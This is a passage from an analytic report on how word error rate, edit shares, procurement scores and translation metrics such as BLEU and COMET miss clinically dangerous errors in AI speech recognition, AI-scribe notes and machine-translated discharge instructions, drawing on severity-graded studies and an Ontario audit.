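Some of the instructions that GEPA produced are doubtful. They tell the judge to treat a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as minor, although this doubles a drug's daily dose, and to treat a change from "two days" to "two weeks" the same way. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, treat a change from "two hours" to "two days" of intense pain as dangerous, because a reader may think the case is less urgent. Anyone adopting the judge should therefore have clinicians review its instructions as well as its test score.

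Like WER, the judge also needs a correct transcript, so it can't grade live calls on its own.

Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, which makes Dora and has a commercial interest in showing that it can check such calls for safety. Ufonia cannot share its recordings, so outsiders can repeat the analysis only on the mock consultations.

### The same consultations with added noise

Jiang and colleagues tested how a worse recording affects the finished note when nothing else changes. They started with 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio, in which actors played patients with heart, lung, stomach, skin or joint complaints. They added either the noise of an office, cafeteria or street, or other people talking, to each recording, using three levels of each. The consultation audio had about 32 times the power of the noise at the mildest level and about 3 times at the strongest.

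OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version. The language model Qwen3-235B then turned each transcript into a structured note, using the same instructions and settings that removed random variation. To make a reference list of clinical facts, GPT-5.2 extracted them from each human transcript, and physicians corrected the list. GPT-5.2 then graded each note against those facts on a five-grade scale. The researchers counted a note as unsafe if it received either of the two lowest grades, which are for major errors.

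| Added sound | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54% | 13.6% |
| Mild background noise | 17.25% | 27.2% |
| Medium background noise | 18.02% | 25.7% |
| Strong background noise | 20.63% | 40.4% |
| Medium background speech | 30.00% | 78.7% |
| Strong background speech | 54.68% | 91.5% |

Mild background noise raised WER by 0.71 percentage points, and the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. In the formula H = N × c, the number of word errors (N) rose by about 4%, so nearly all of the increase in harm (H) came from the average harm per error (c). Even the mildest background speech made 66.9% of the notes unsafe.

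WER still ranks these conditions well. The six rows form 15 pairs, and in 14 of them the condition with the higher WER also has more unsafe notes. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.87, compared with 0.21 for the single utterances. The exception is mild and medium background noise, which differ by only four notes. A high correlation is expected when the same cause, here the noise, produces both trivial and serious errors.

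The size of a change in WER is a much worse guide to safety than its direction. Going from no added noise to mild background noise raised WER by 0.71 points and unsafe notes by 13.6 points. Going from medium to strong background speech raised WER by 24.7 points and unsafe notes by 12.9 points. If a clinic had set an alarm for a 5-point rise in WER, strong background noise would not have triggered it, even though unsafe notes tripled.

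Other simple measures would not have revealed the problem either. With mild background noise, the urgency level in the notes stayed the same in 93% of consultations, and the average grade fell only from 4.62 to 4.45. But 44% of the notes contained at least one false safety warning that was absent from the version without noise.

The paper doesn't report how well GPT-5.2's grades matched physicians' own, so the unsafe rates themselves may be too high or too low. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy, since the same model graded all of them, and a doubling from 37 to 74 notes is too large to put down to chance. Some of the 13.6% without added noise may also be the fault of the model that wrote the notes. (Two of the seven authors work for iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that sells speech recognition.)

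Safety changed independently of WER most clearly when the researchers changed how the system wrote notes. The new version had to support each important statement with a quotation from the transcript. A second pass removed unsupported statements, and a simple program rejected any quotation that didn't appear word for word. Unsafe notes fell from 91.5% to 71.0% with strong background speech and from 40.4% to 33.5% with strong background noise. WER didn't change, because the transcripts were the same. But this method can't repair the transcript, so if the recogniser has dropped a "don't", as it did when the patient denied having a rash, the note can quote the faulty sentence exactly.

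### Negations, numbers and drug names

Much of the danger comes from a few kinds of words. Jiang and colleagues counted consultations in which at least one clinical term had gained or lost a negation, such as "no fever" transcribed as "fever". The share of consultations with such an error rose from 19% without added noise to 40% with strong background noise, while WER rose by only 4 points.

Whether such an error reaches the note depends partly on what else people say. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight note-writing language models on transcripts with deliberately inserted errors. Repetition elsewhere in the conversation repaired 38.6% of the damage. Flipped negations and mix-ups between similar-sounding medical words were more likely to survive when nobody repeated the information, and a patient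 may mention a painful knee several times but an allergy only once.

Drug doses are a particular worry because a recogniser has only the audio. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that the recogniser can't see the packaging to confirm the drug's name or the quantity.

One response is to calculate a separate error rate for medical terms. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) built a fixed list of 19,373 names of drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A program removes all other words from both the reference and the transcript, then calculates WER on what remains. It treats a name of several words as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" counts as one error, with no credit for "insulin".

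The gap between two recognisers can be much larger on one rate than on the other. On the doctors' side of PriMock57, MedASR, a recogniser trained on medical dictation, had a WER of 42.8%, against 19.1% for a small version of Whisper, but their error rates on medical terms were 24.5% and 23.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 2.7% of the words in those consultations were on the list of medical terms, so they had almost no effect on WER. On a set of accented English recordings with many drug names, MedASR did better on both rates, but its lead was much larger on medical terms (18.6% against 30.8%) than on all words (17.9% against 23.0%).

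The medical error rate doesn't show that MedASR is as safe as Whisper in conversation. The list of medical terms omits "not", so the rate ignores lost negations. The list also omits bare numbers, so transcribing "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" doesn't raise the medical error rate. Most laboratory tests are missing too, because Behling, who works for the tool's publisher, Nordis Tech, found no suitable list that the tool could redistribute. A separate rate for drug names is a useful addition to WER, but a hospital would also need to check negations and numbers.

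### Sentences that nobody said

Recognisers also invent whole sentences. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises the best-known study of this, *Careless Whisper* (2024) by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. According to that summary, they ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, from a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions had harmful content, such as violence or false associations, which comes to roughly 50 clips. Errors this rare would hardly affect WER. The researchers graded the content of the invented text, not its effect on patients' care.

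Recognisers often invent text when nobody is speaking, and WER also cannot measure this error in a silent recording. The correct transcript contains no words, so the formula would divide by zero. Behling's tool skips such recordings, but a consultation may include long silences while the doctor examines the patient or types.

More recent tests have measured how often speech recognisers write words when no one is speaking. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 did so for 61.9% of 42 silent clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of sounds other than speech. Three versions of Whisper had the same word error rate of 3.5% on a standard set of English audiobook recordings, but wrote words for between 35.7% and 61.9% of the silent clips. The rates depend heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Whisper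 large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

Newer recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced invented text for 25.2% of the files in a set of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, though its developers also built the test.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a change to Whisper that removed more than 80% of the text the model invented on recordings without speech. The change did not reduce its accuracy on speech, so WER would not show the improvement.

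A recogniser can also leave out words that were spoken. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper retrained for Malay, partly on recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. A medical scribe that did this might omit a patient's brief "no". Zolkepli then retrained Whisper on both silence and speech. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

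None of these newer tests measured how much harm the invented text could do. "Thank you for watching", a typical invention, would look out of place in a medical transcript, and a doctor would probably delete it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' noisy recordings, a patient described a dull ache in the ankle and the recogniser added "I take Metformin". Metformin is a common diabetes drug, so nothing about the sentence would make a reader suspicious.

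### Which speakers are at greater risk?

Differences in WER between groups of speakers are well documented, but there is much less evidence on differences in harm. *Careless Whisper* found that invented text was more common for people with longer pauses in their speech, which are a symptom of aphasia. The patients at greatest risk may therefore be those who find it hardest to notice and correct an error.

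Accent may matter less for the finished note than for the transcript. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the patient's accent nor their personality significantly changed the total number of errors in AI scribes' notes on simulated consultations. An unchanged total doesn't establish that the risk is equal, because the errors could be more serious. According to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade press report on the same study, recognition was good for speakers with a cleft palate but much weaker for those with a phonological impairment, who mix up or leave out speech sounds.

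To settle this question, clinicians would have to grade transcript errors separately for each group. Ellis and colleagues had clinicians grade errors across their whole sample, but studies that grade them by group seem to be missing. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, call for regular audits of AI scribes, similar to the checks on medical devices after they go on sale. These audits would use recordings that represent real patients and measures that go beyond WER.

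## What do reviews of AI-written medical notes find when errors are graded by severity?

Most errors in AI-written notes are minor. But when doctors at a Californian health system graded drafts from real visits, about one draft in twenty had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Software can easily record the share of words that doctors edit, but that share doesn't show whether they found the dangerous errors.

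### Why word error rate doesn't apply to notes

A transcript should contain every word people said, but a medical note should leave most of them out. The AI scribe selects what matters for the patient's care, rewords it and sorts it under headings such as "history" and "plan". Two doctors could write equally good notes on the same visit with hardly a sentence in common, so there is no single correct note to count word errors against. A scribe can also turn a perfect transcript into a bad note by leaving out an allergy or adding a blood test that nobody mentioned.

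Researchers sometimes use BLEU and similar metrics to score notes against an expert's note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) argue in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* that these metrics mostly measure similarity of wording and miss differences in medical meaning.

A working clinic has no expert note to compare the AI draft with, so the main easy measure left is how much of the draft doctors change. Someone has to read the notes to find out how serious the errors are, and few researchers have done this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

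### Inventions and omissions

Asgari's team ran 18 experiments, each on 25 mock consultations, with different instructions and ways of producing a note. This produced 450 notes, nearly all by GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. They marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

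| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.5%) | 84 (44% of inventions) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.5%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

An invention was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, which is the result that the paper emphasises. But omissions were so much more common that they still made up 77% of the major errors. Anyone who checked only for invented text would have missed most of the danger. (The comparison is rough, because one missing fact can account for several sentences in the transcript.)

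Grading by severity also changed how large an improvement seemed. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut omissions across the 25 notes from 191 to 54, a fall of 72%, but cut major omissions from 61 to none. But when the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, it made 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in an experiment without that step.

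Clinicians also wrote notes from transcripts. They invented slightly more than the model did but left out less, so an AI scribe's errors should be compared with doctors' errors rather than with a perfect note.

The error rates themselves are out of date because the model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. All the authors worked for Tortus, a company that makes this kind of software. However, a Japanese hospital graded AI-written rehabilitation summaries by the same criteria and got a similar result for inventions. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, 10 of 19 inventions were major, although the reviewers found only one omission.

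### Doctors' grades of their own notes

The evidence from real visits comes from the University of California, Davis, where 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked each doctor to grade 20 of their own drafts, ten on each of two days. Most graded fewer, and together they graded 356 drafts, 4.7% of the notes.

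The doctors looked for four types of error: omissions, invented information, real information included wrongly (attributed to the wrong person, for example) and bias. They graded each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potentially serious and imminent risk of harm), assuming nobody would correct it. One doctor gave a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A false statement that the patient had diabetes got a 4, and leaving out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed got a 5.

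| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it was graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrong inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error with a grade of 4 or 5. If the same share applied to the 7,545 ungraded drafts, about 400 of them would have had such an error. As in Asgari's study, omissions were the most common type of error, but inventions were more likely to be serious (22% compared with 11%).

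The 5.3% rests on only 19 cases, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the doctors who volunteered may not be typical of other doctors. They also graded from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, and nobody checked the drafts against a recording. A doctor who had forgotten a patient's remark couldn't notice that it was missing, so the real share of drafts with serious errors may well be higher. It could also be lower, because no second reviewer checked whether a doctor had graded an error too harshly. The method is at least quick, since entering the grades took a median of 38 seconds per draft.

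### What does the share of edited words measure?

The company that supplied the scribe also counted the words doctors added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. This edit share is the word error rate with the final note as the reference. If the doctor overlooks a wrong dose, it stays in the reference, so the formula treats it as correct.

Taylor and colleagues measured the edit share for 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and doctors left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Some of those drafts may have been perfect, and others may have gone unread. Individual doctors' average edit shares ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. British general practitioners also vary widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 users of these tools, 41% reported correcting nearly all their AI-written documentation and 16% reported correcting a tenth of it or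 less.

The researchers didn't link the edits to the grades, so their data can't show whether doctors made more changes to the drafts with serious errors. A comparison of specialties gives some reason for doubt. The ear, nose and throat doctors found nothing of concern in the 26 drafts they graded, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes. Family doctors did find errors, but their median was 8.3%. (Only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part, and the notes with edit data weren't necessarily the ones they graded.)

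One explanation is that doctors edit for many reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. Some changed "due to" to "likely due to" in case a diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

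Many of the edits concern clinical content, though. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), by the same group, compared drafts with final versions of 200 notes. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures and 27% involved medication, while only about 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. One doctor changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). That edit replaced a meaningless dose with a usable one, but it would barely raise the edit share of a long note.

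Many edits also add information without correcting anything. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274.

The formula also varies. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* counts changed characters and divides by the length of the longer version. If a doctor cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, the scribe company's formula gives an edit share of 200%, and the paper's gives about 67%. A hospital that compares two products by their edit shares should first check that both companies calculate them the same way.

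### Can editing reveal the errors that doctors miss?

An edit shows only that a doctor noticed something, so a manager who sees only the edits can't tell whether the scribe has improved or the doctor has become less careful. Suppose a draft has 10 errors and the doctor corrects 8, leaving 2 in the final note. If the doctor gets busier and corrects only 4, the number of edits halves but the remaining errors triple to 6. If the scribe instead improves, so that the draft has only 5 errors and the doctor corrects 4, the number of edits also halves, but only 1 error remains.

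Researchers can separate the two by planting errors, because they then know what the doctor should have found. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error.

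epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives more detail. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing anything, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If those ranges describe the four faulty drafts, then 7 to 9 doctors sent each one unchanged, and at least four more edited it but still didn't fix the error. Counting unedited drafts would therefore miss a good part of the problem. A reply to a message isn't a visit note, however, and a doctor who has just seen the patient may catch more.

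Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch in either kind of text. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider health care, points out that the reader has to notice that something is missing. An omission that the doctor misses also does not appear in the edit data.

Edit share can still be a useful warning sign. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, because a sudden change in either could mean that the scribe has changed or that doctors have become less vigilant. But to measure how many errors remain in the final notes, someone has to compare a sample of them with recordings of the visits.

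### How a total score can hide a serious error

Even when reviewers find a serious error, the way they combine their grades can hide it. Taylor and colleagues gave each draft a score for each of four error types, equal to 1 minus 0.2 times the severity grade, and added the four scores together. A draft whose only error is grade 5 scores 3 out of 4. A draft with a grade 3 omission and a grade 3 invention scores 2.8, so it ranks as worse. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, so at least 8 of the 19 drafts with a serious error scored 3 or more.

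This kind of total is called compensating, because a good result on one part makes up for a bad result on another. The Canadian province of Ontario also used one to help decide which AI scribes to approve for doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose 20 vendors. Vendors first declared that they met basic requirements. Evaluators then scored them out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 (70%) to pass.

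| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

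None of these criteria had a minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for accuracy and still reach 510 points. Even the average approved vendor would have passed without its 12 points for accuracy. Presence in Ontario mattered far more, since a vendor with no points for it needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent vendors the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both. The audit sorts the errors by type and does not grade their severity, but a wrong drug could change a patient's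 treatment.

The real performance may have been worse, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score for it. The minimum matters more because, with a pass mark of 70%, a vendor that scores zero for accuracy can still pass unless accuracy carries more than 30% of the total. If Supply Ontario had raised accuracy from 20 points to 100, a vendor with zero for accuracy and full marks elsewhere would still have scored 510 out of 610, or 84%.

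A minimum accuracy score could have the same weakness on a smaller scale, if a thorough history earns enough points to make up for a wrong drug. A stricter rule would reject any system that records the wrong drug, but it would require testing each system on more than two recordings, because a system that gets the drug wrong in one visit out of 20 has a 90% chance of getting it right in both.

### Replies to the audit

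Supply Ontario rejected the call for more weight, arguing that the basic requirements and the scored criteria together already gave accuracy, security and bias enough. But vendors met the basic requirements by declaring that they did, so that stage wouldn't have caught an inaccurate scribe. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future, but it described them as a way to emphasise security and privacy and didn't mention accuracy.

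Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had arisen only in testing, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, answered that scribes were already in use, including by her own doctor. The audit doesn't show that any patient came to harm, but tests are meant to predict what will happen in use, and Supply Ontario approved these systems after seeing the errors.

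Others objected that the systems were old. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk called them "2024-era scribes" and pointed out that better ones had since appeared. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a meeting where Spence presented the audit, says the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025. Either way, 12 out of 20 can't be taken as the rate for scribes on sale now.

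Newer scribes still make mistakes. A doctor interviewed for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) considered his scribe highly accurate, but it had once recorded a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker. Even if scribes improved, an inaccurate new system could pass under the same scoring method as easily as an old one.

Falk and Crawford both raised a more serious objection, that doctors review the notes. Review does remove many errors, as Zhou and colleagues found with dictated notes, but Ontario didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two doctors who use AI scribes, write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that physicians were also assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. A doctor who trusts that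 assurance may read the draft less carefully.

How well review catches errors matters more as use grows. A later national programme, which did include live demonstrations when choosing vendors, has covered more than 11.5 million patient visits, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. About 90% of the clinicians found the tool valuable and roughly three-quarters saved time, but neither figure measures the errors left in their notes. If one in 1,000 final notes still had a serious error, about 11,500 notes would be affected.

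## Do translation quality scores catch the errors that mislead readers?

People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they may not notice a fluent mistake until they have acted on it. Automatic quality scores miss many such mistakes, and so do average ratings from people. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had translators rate machine translations of hospital instructions. The Chinese versions averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, yet 52% of their sections had errors that could affect a patient's care.

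### A lost "not", a wrong number and a missing warning

To compute BLEU, a program finds what share of the translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word phrases, also occur in the human reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "Do not give your child more than two tablets in one day." Three possible translations would score as follows, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

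| Translation | Problem | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Do give your child more than two tablets in one day. | Lost negation | 0.84 |
| Do not give your child more than ten tablets in one day. | Wrong number | 0.73 |
| Your child should have no more than two tablets a day. | None | 0.26 |

Dropping "not" leaves 11 words that all match, and it breaks only one phrase of each length. The correct translation scores far lower because it uses different words. Omitting a warning also lowers the score only slightly. If a translated 100-word leaflet omits a ten-word warning at the end but otherwise matches the reference, it scores 0.89. If the translation is ten words longer elsewhere, the penalty for shortness disappears.

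COMET and other learned metrics use a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, from which they predict a quality rating. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a good rewording can still score well. But the predicted rating drops sharply for a lost "not" only if the network learned in training that this small change matters a lot. Some metrics train on ratings from MQM, a scheme that gives severe errors more weight. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites a test in which a strong learned metric failed to detect removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. Mistranslated numbers are probably a similar problem, since "two" and "ten" occur in much the same contexts. Learned metrics seem better at detecting omissions.

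### Blind spots in two kinds of Chinese

The evidence on omissions comes from Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* They made 1,031 pairs, each consisting of an English translation by GPT-4o-mini and a copy with a single error added, such as "king" for "duke" or "pigeon" for "crow". In another 334 pairs, the copy had a harmless change, such as different punctuation.

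All the metrics distinguished a translation from the same words in random order. The learned metrics COMET, XCOMET and MetricX were sensitive to a missing subject or object, but BLEU and GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a rating, were not. No metric reliably detected a wrong tense or title. MetricX did best overall, perhaps because its training data included artificial omissions, but it failed to penalise output in modern Chinese instead of English.

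These results may make the metrics look worse than they are. The researchers standardised each metric's score changes, which normally means subtracting the average change. If they did that, a metric that "failed" on an error may still have lowered the translation's score, but by less than average.

Classical Chinese often leaves out the subject and has no tenses, so a translator has to work out both from context. Mistakes in subject or tense are probably less common in translations of modern leaflets. The finding that BLEU is weak on omissions should apply more widely, since the faulty text was ordinary English. But the study didn't test lost negations or wrong numbers, which are among the most dangerous errors in medical text.

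Metrics have a different problem with slang, where a literal translation can be wrong. For *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts, which people graded from 0 to 3. In one post, the writer asked what something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. This was translated as a question about how many metres the person had bought, and the metric XCOMET scored the translation 0.88 out of 1.

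XCOMET scored 29% of the sampled translations above 0.7 even though people had graded them 0 or 1. The researchers had balanced the sample across the four grades, so about half of the translations were poor by design, and XCOMET scored about 59% of those above 0.7. In a service where only 10% of translations were poor, the same miss rate would mean that about 6% of all translations were poor but scored highly.

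The paper also reports a "severity inversion", in which scores rise as errors get worse. The average scores only partly support this:

| Worst error | People (0–3) | CometKiwi | XCOMET | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Minor | 1.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Moderate | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Severe | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

All three metrics scored translations with severe errors higher than translations with no errors. Among the translations with errors, XCOMET and CometKiwi (a version of COMET that needs no reference) scored severe errors slightly lower than minor ones, and BERTScore hardly distinguished them. The ranking was wrong mostly because the error-free translations scored low, probably because a good translation of slang departs from the literal wording. Anyone who used these metrics to choose between translations of slang would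 often pick the wrong one.

Language models did better as judges, but they still often disagreed with people. Their agreement with people's grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for GPT-5.5. Of the translations that people gave the lowest grade, GPT-5.5 gave only 17% that grade. A small model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same grade as people 32% of the time by itself and 44% of the time with short notes explaining the slang, so missing knowledge seems to be part of the problem.

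The researchers chose posts full of slang and wordplay, so XCOMET's miss rate won't apply to machinery manuals or most medical text. It is a reason for caution when monitoring translated chat messages or online comments.

### Detecting critical errors

A quality score weighs a serious error against everything the translation gets right. Critical error detection instead classifies a translation by whether it contains an error that could have serious consequences. The WMT translation contests added this task in 2021. According to Oksanen, it covered changes of meaning with health, safety, legal or financial consequences, such as a removed negation or a wrong number. The best English-to-German system reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. A system can't do well on this measure by labelling every translation safe.

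Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested language models on the task. Their more detailed instructions listed five kinds of critical error: toxic language, safety risks, wrong names, reversed negation or sentiment, and wrong numbers, dates or units. The table gives the Matthews correlations for three of their systems. XLM-R, an older kind of model, classifies text but doesn't write it.

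| Test set (English to German) | XLM-R-large | GPT-4o, brief instructions | GPT-4o-mini, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| WMT 2022 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The errors in SynCED-EnDe are partly artificial and clear-cut, and GPT-4o found nearly all of them without special training. It did much worse on the subtler errors of WMT 2021, so a detector's score on planted errors doesn't reliably predict how many real ones it will catch. Even the trained model did no better on WMT 2021 than the contest's best system, although the two results may come from different parts of the data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do considerably better.

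The detailed instructions also told the models to answer "no error" when unsure. A hospital would probably want them to flag a possible error instead, because a missed error could injure someone, while a false alarm takes a translator a few minutes to check.

Oksanen tested detection on farm machinery manuals, in which a wrong unit or a lost "not" can also injure someone. The test had 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages. Oksanen trained one copy of a small language model to translate the manuals back into English, so that an expert who reads only English could look for differences. Training raised the model's COMET score from 80.0 to 84.9, but the share of planted errors still visible in its English fell from 87% to 67%. These percentages exclude missing conditions, which the study couldn't measure reliably.

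The model had learned the instructions manuals usually contain, and it restored them when translating. In an Estonian manual, a planted error had weakened "Used oil must be collected" to "should be collected", but the trained model's English had "must" again, so the expert would have seen nothing wrong. Anyone choosing between the two versions by COMET score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

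Oksanen trained another copy to compare the English with the translation. It caught 90% of the same errors, up from 22% before training, but missed every case where the unit of a tightening torque changed from Nm (newton metres) to N. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught every planted number and unit error, though it flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different thousands separator. On real Finnish translations, 19 of the trained model's 20 alerts were false. A reviewer who gets 19 false alarms for each real difference could soon stop taking the alerts seriously, even if most of the planted errors are easy to catch.

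### Hospital instructions in four languages

Martos and colleagues used 34 sets of discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued in 2023 and 2024. These instructions tell families how to care for a patient who has left hospital. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The researchers also tried adapting the software with the hospital's translated leaflets, but in a small preliminary test this helped only with Vietnamese, so they used the standard version for the other languages.

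The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Two other professional translators per language shared the scoring, without knowing which version came from the software. The same person scored both versions of each section. The translators scored each version from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (whether it was accurate, complete and appropriate), meaning, and severity of errors.

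An error was "clinically impactful" if its severity score was 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care) or 3 (delays care). Pediatricians rescored errors when the translators were unsure of the clinical impact. In one error that scored 1, an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, referred instead to a "test tube". Another translation left out the advice to take rescue medication. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which scored 2.

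In each cell of the table, the machine translation comes first and the professional one second.

| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Sections with impactful errors | Documents with impactful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 / 4.20 | 4.61 / 4.70 | 7% / 7% | 23.5% / 11.8% |
| Chinese | 3.02 / 3.91 | 4.23 / 4.72 | 52% / 20% | 88.2% / 58.8% |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 / 3.70 | 3.82 / 4.36 | 41% / 14% | 82.4% / 38.2% |
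| Somali | 2.08 / 3.79 | 2.59 / 4.45 | 92% / 13% | 97.1% / 32.4% |

The Chinese machine translations had a higher adequacy score than the Vietnamese ones but more sections with impactful errors. This is possible because adequacy covers the whole section, and one wrong word among fifty good ones may lower the score by only a point. Different people scored each language, so the comparison is rough. Still, a learned metric that predicted these adequacy scores perfectly would have ranked the Chinese translations higher. The scores for meaning were more consistent with the pattern of harm, since Chinese scored lower (3.31) than Vietnamese (3.45).

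In Spanish, fluency misled in the other direction. The machine translations were clearly less fluent than the professional ones, but each set had 10 sections with impactful errors. A hospital that judged by fluency would have rejected translations that were just as safe by that count. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gap of 0.2 points or more would matter. The Spanish machine translations met that standard for adequacy and severity but narrowly missed it for meaning.

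All four scores came from people, so the study isn't a direct test of BLEU or COMET. The translators may have recognised the machine's style, which could have influenced their scores. The results also apply to only one product. The hospital had preferred it to a large language model, partly because it worried that a language model would invent text.

### From sections to whole documents

Families receive a whole document, and one dangerous section is enough to mislead them. The 34 documents had an average of 4.35 sections. If each section has a probability p of containing an impactful error, and errors fall independently, the probability that a document with m sections contains at least one is:

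P = 1 − (1 − p)^m

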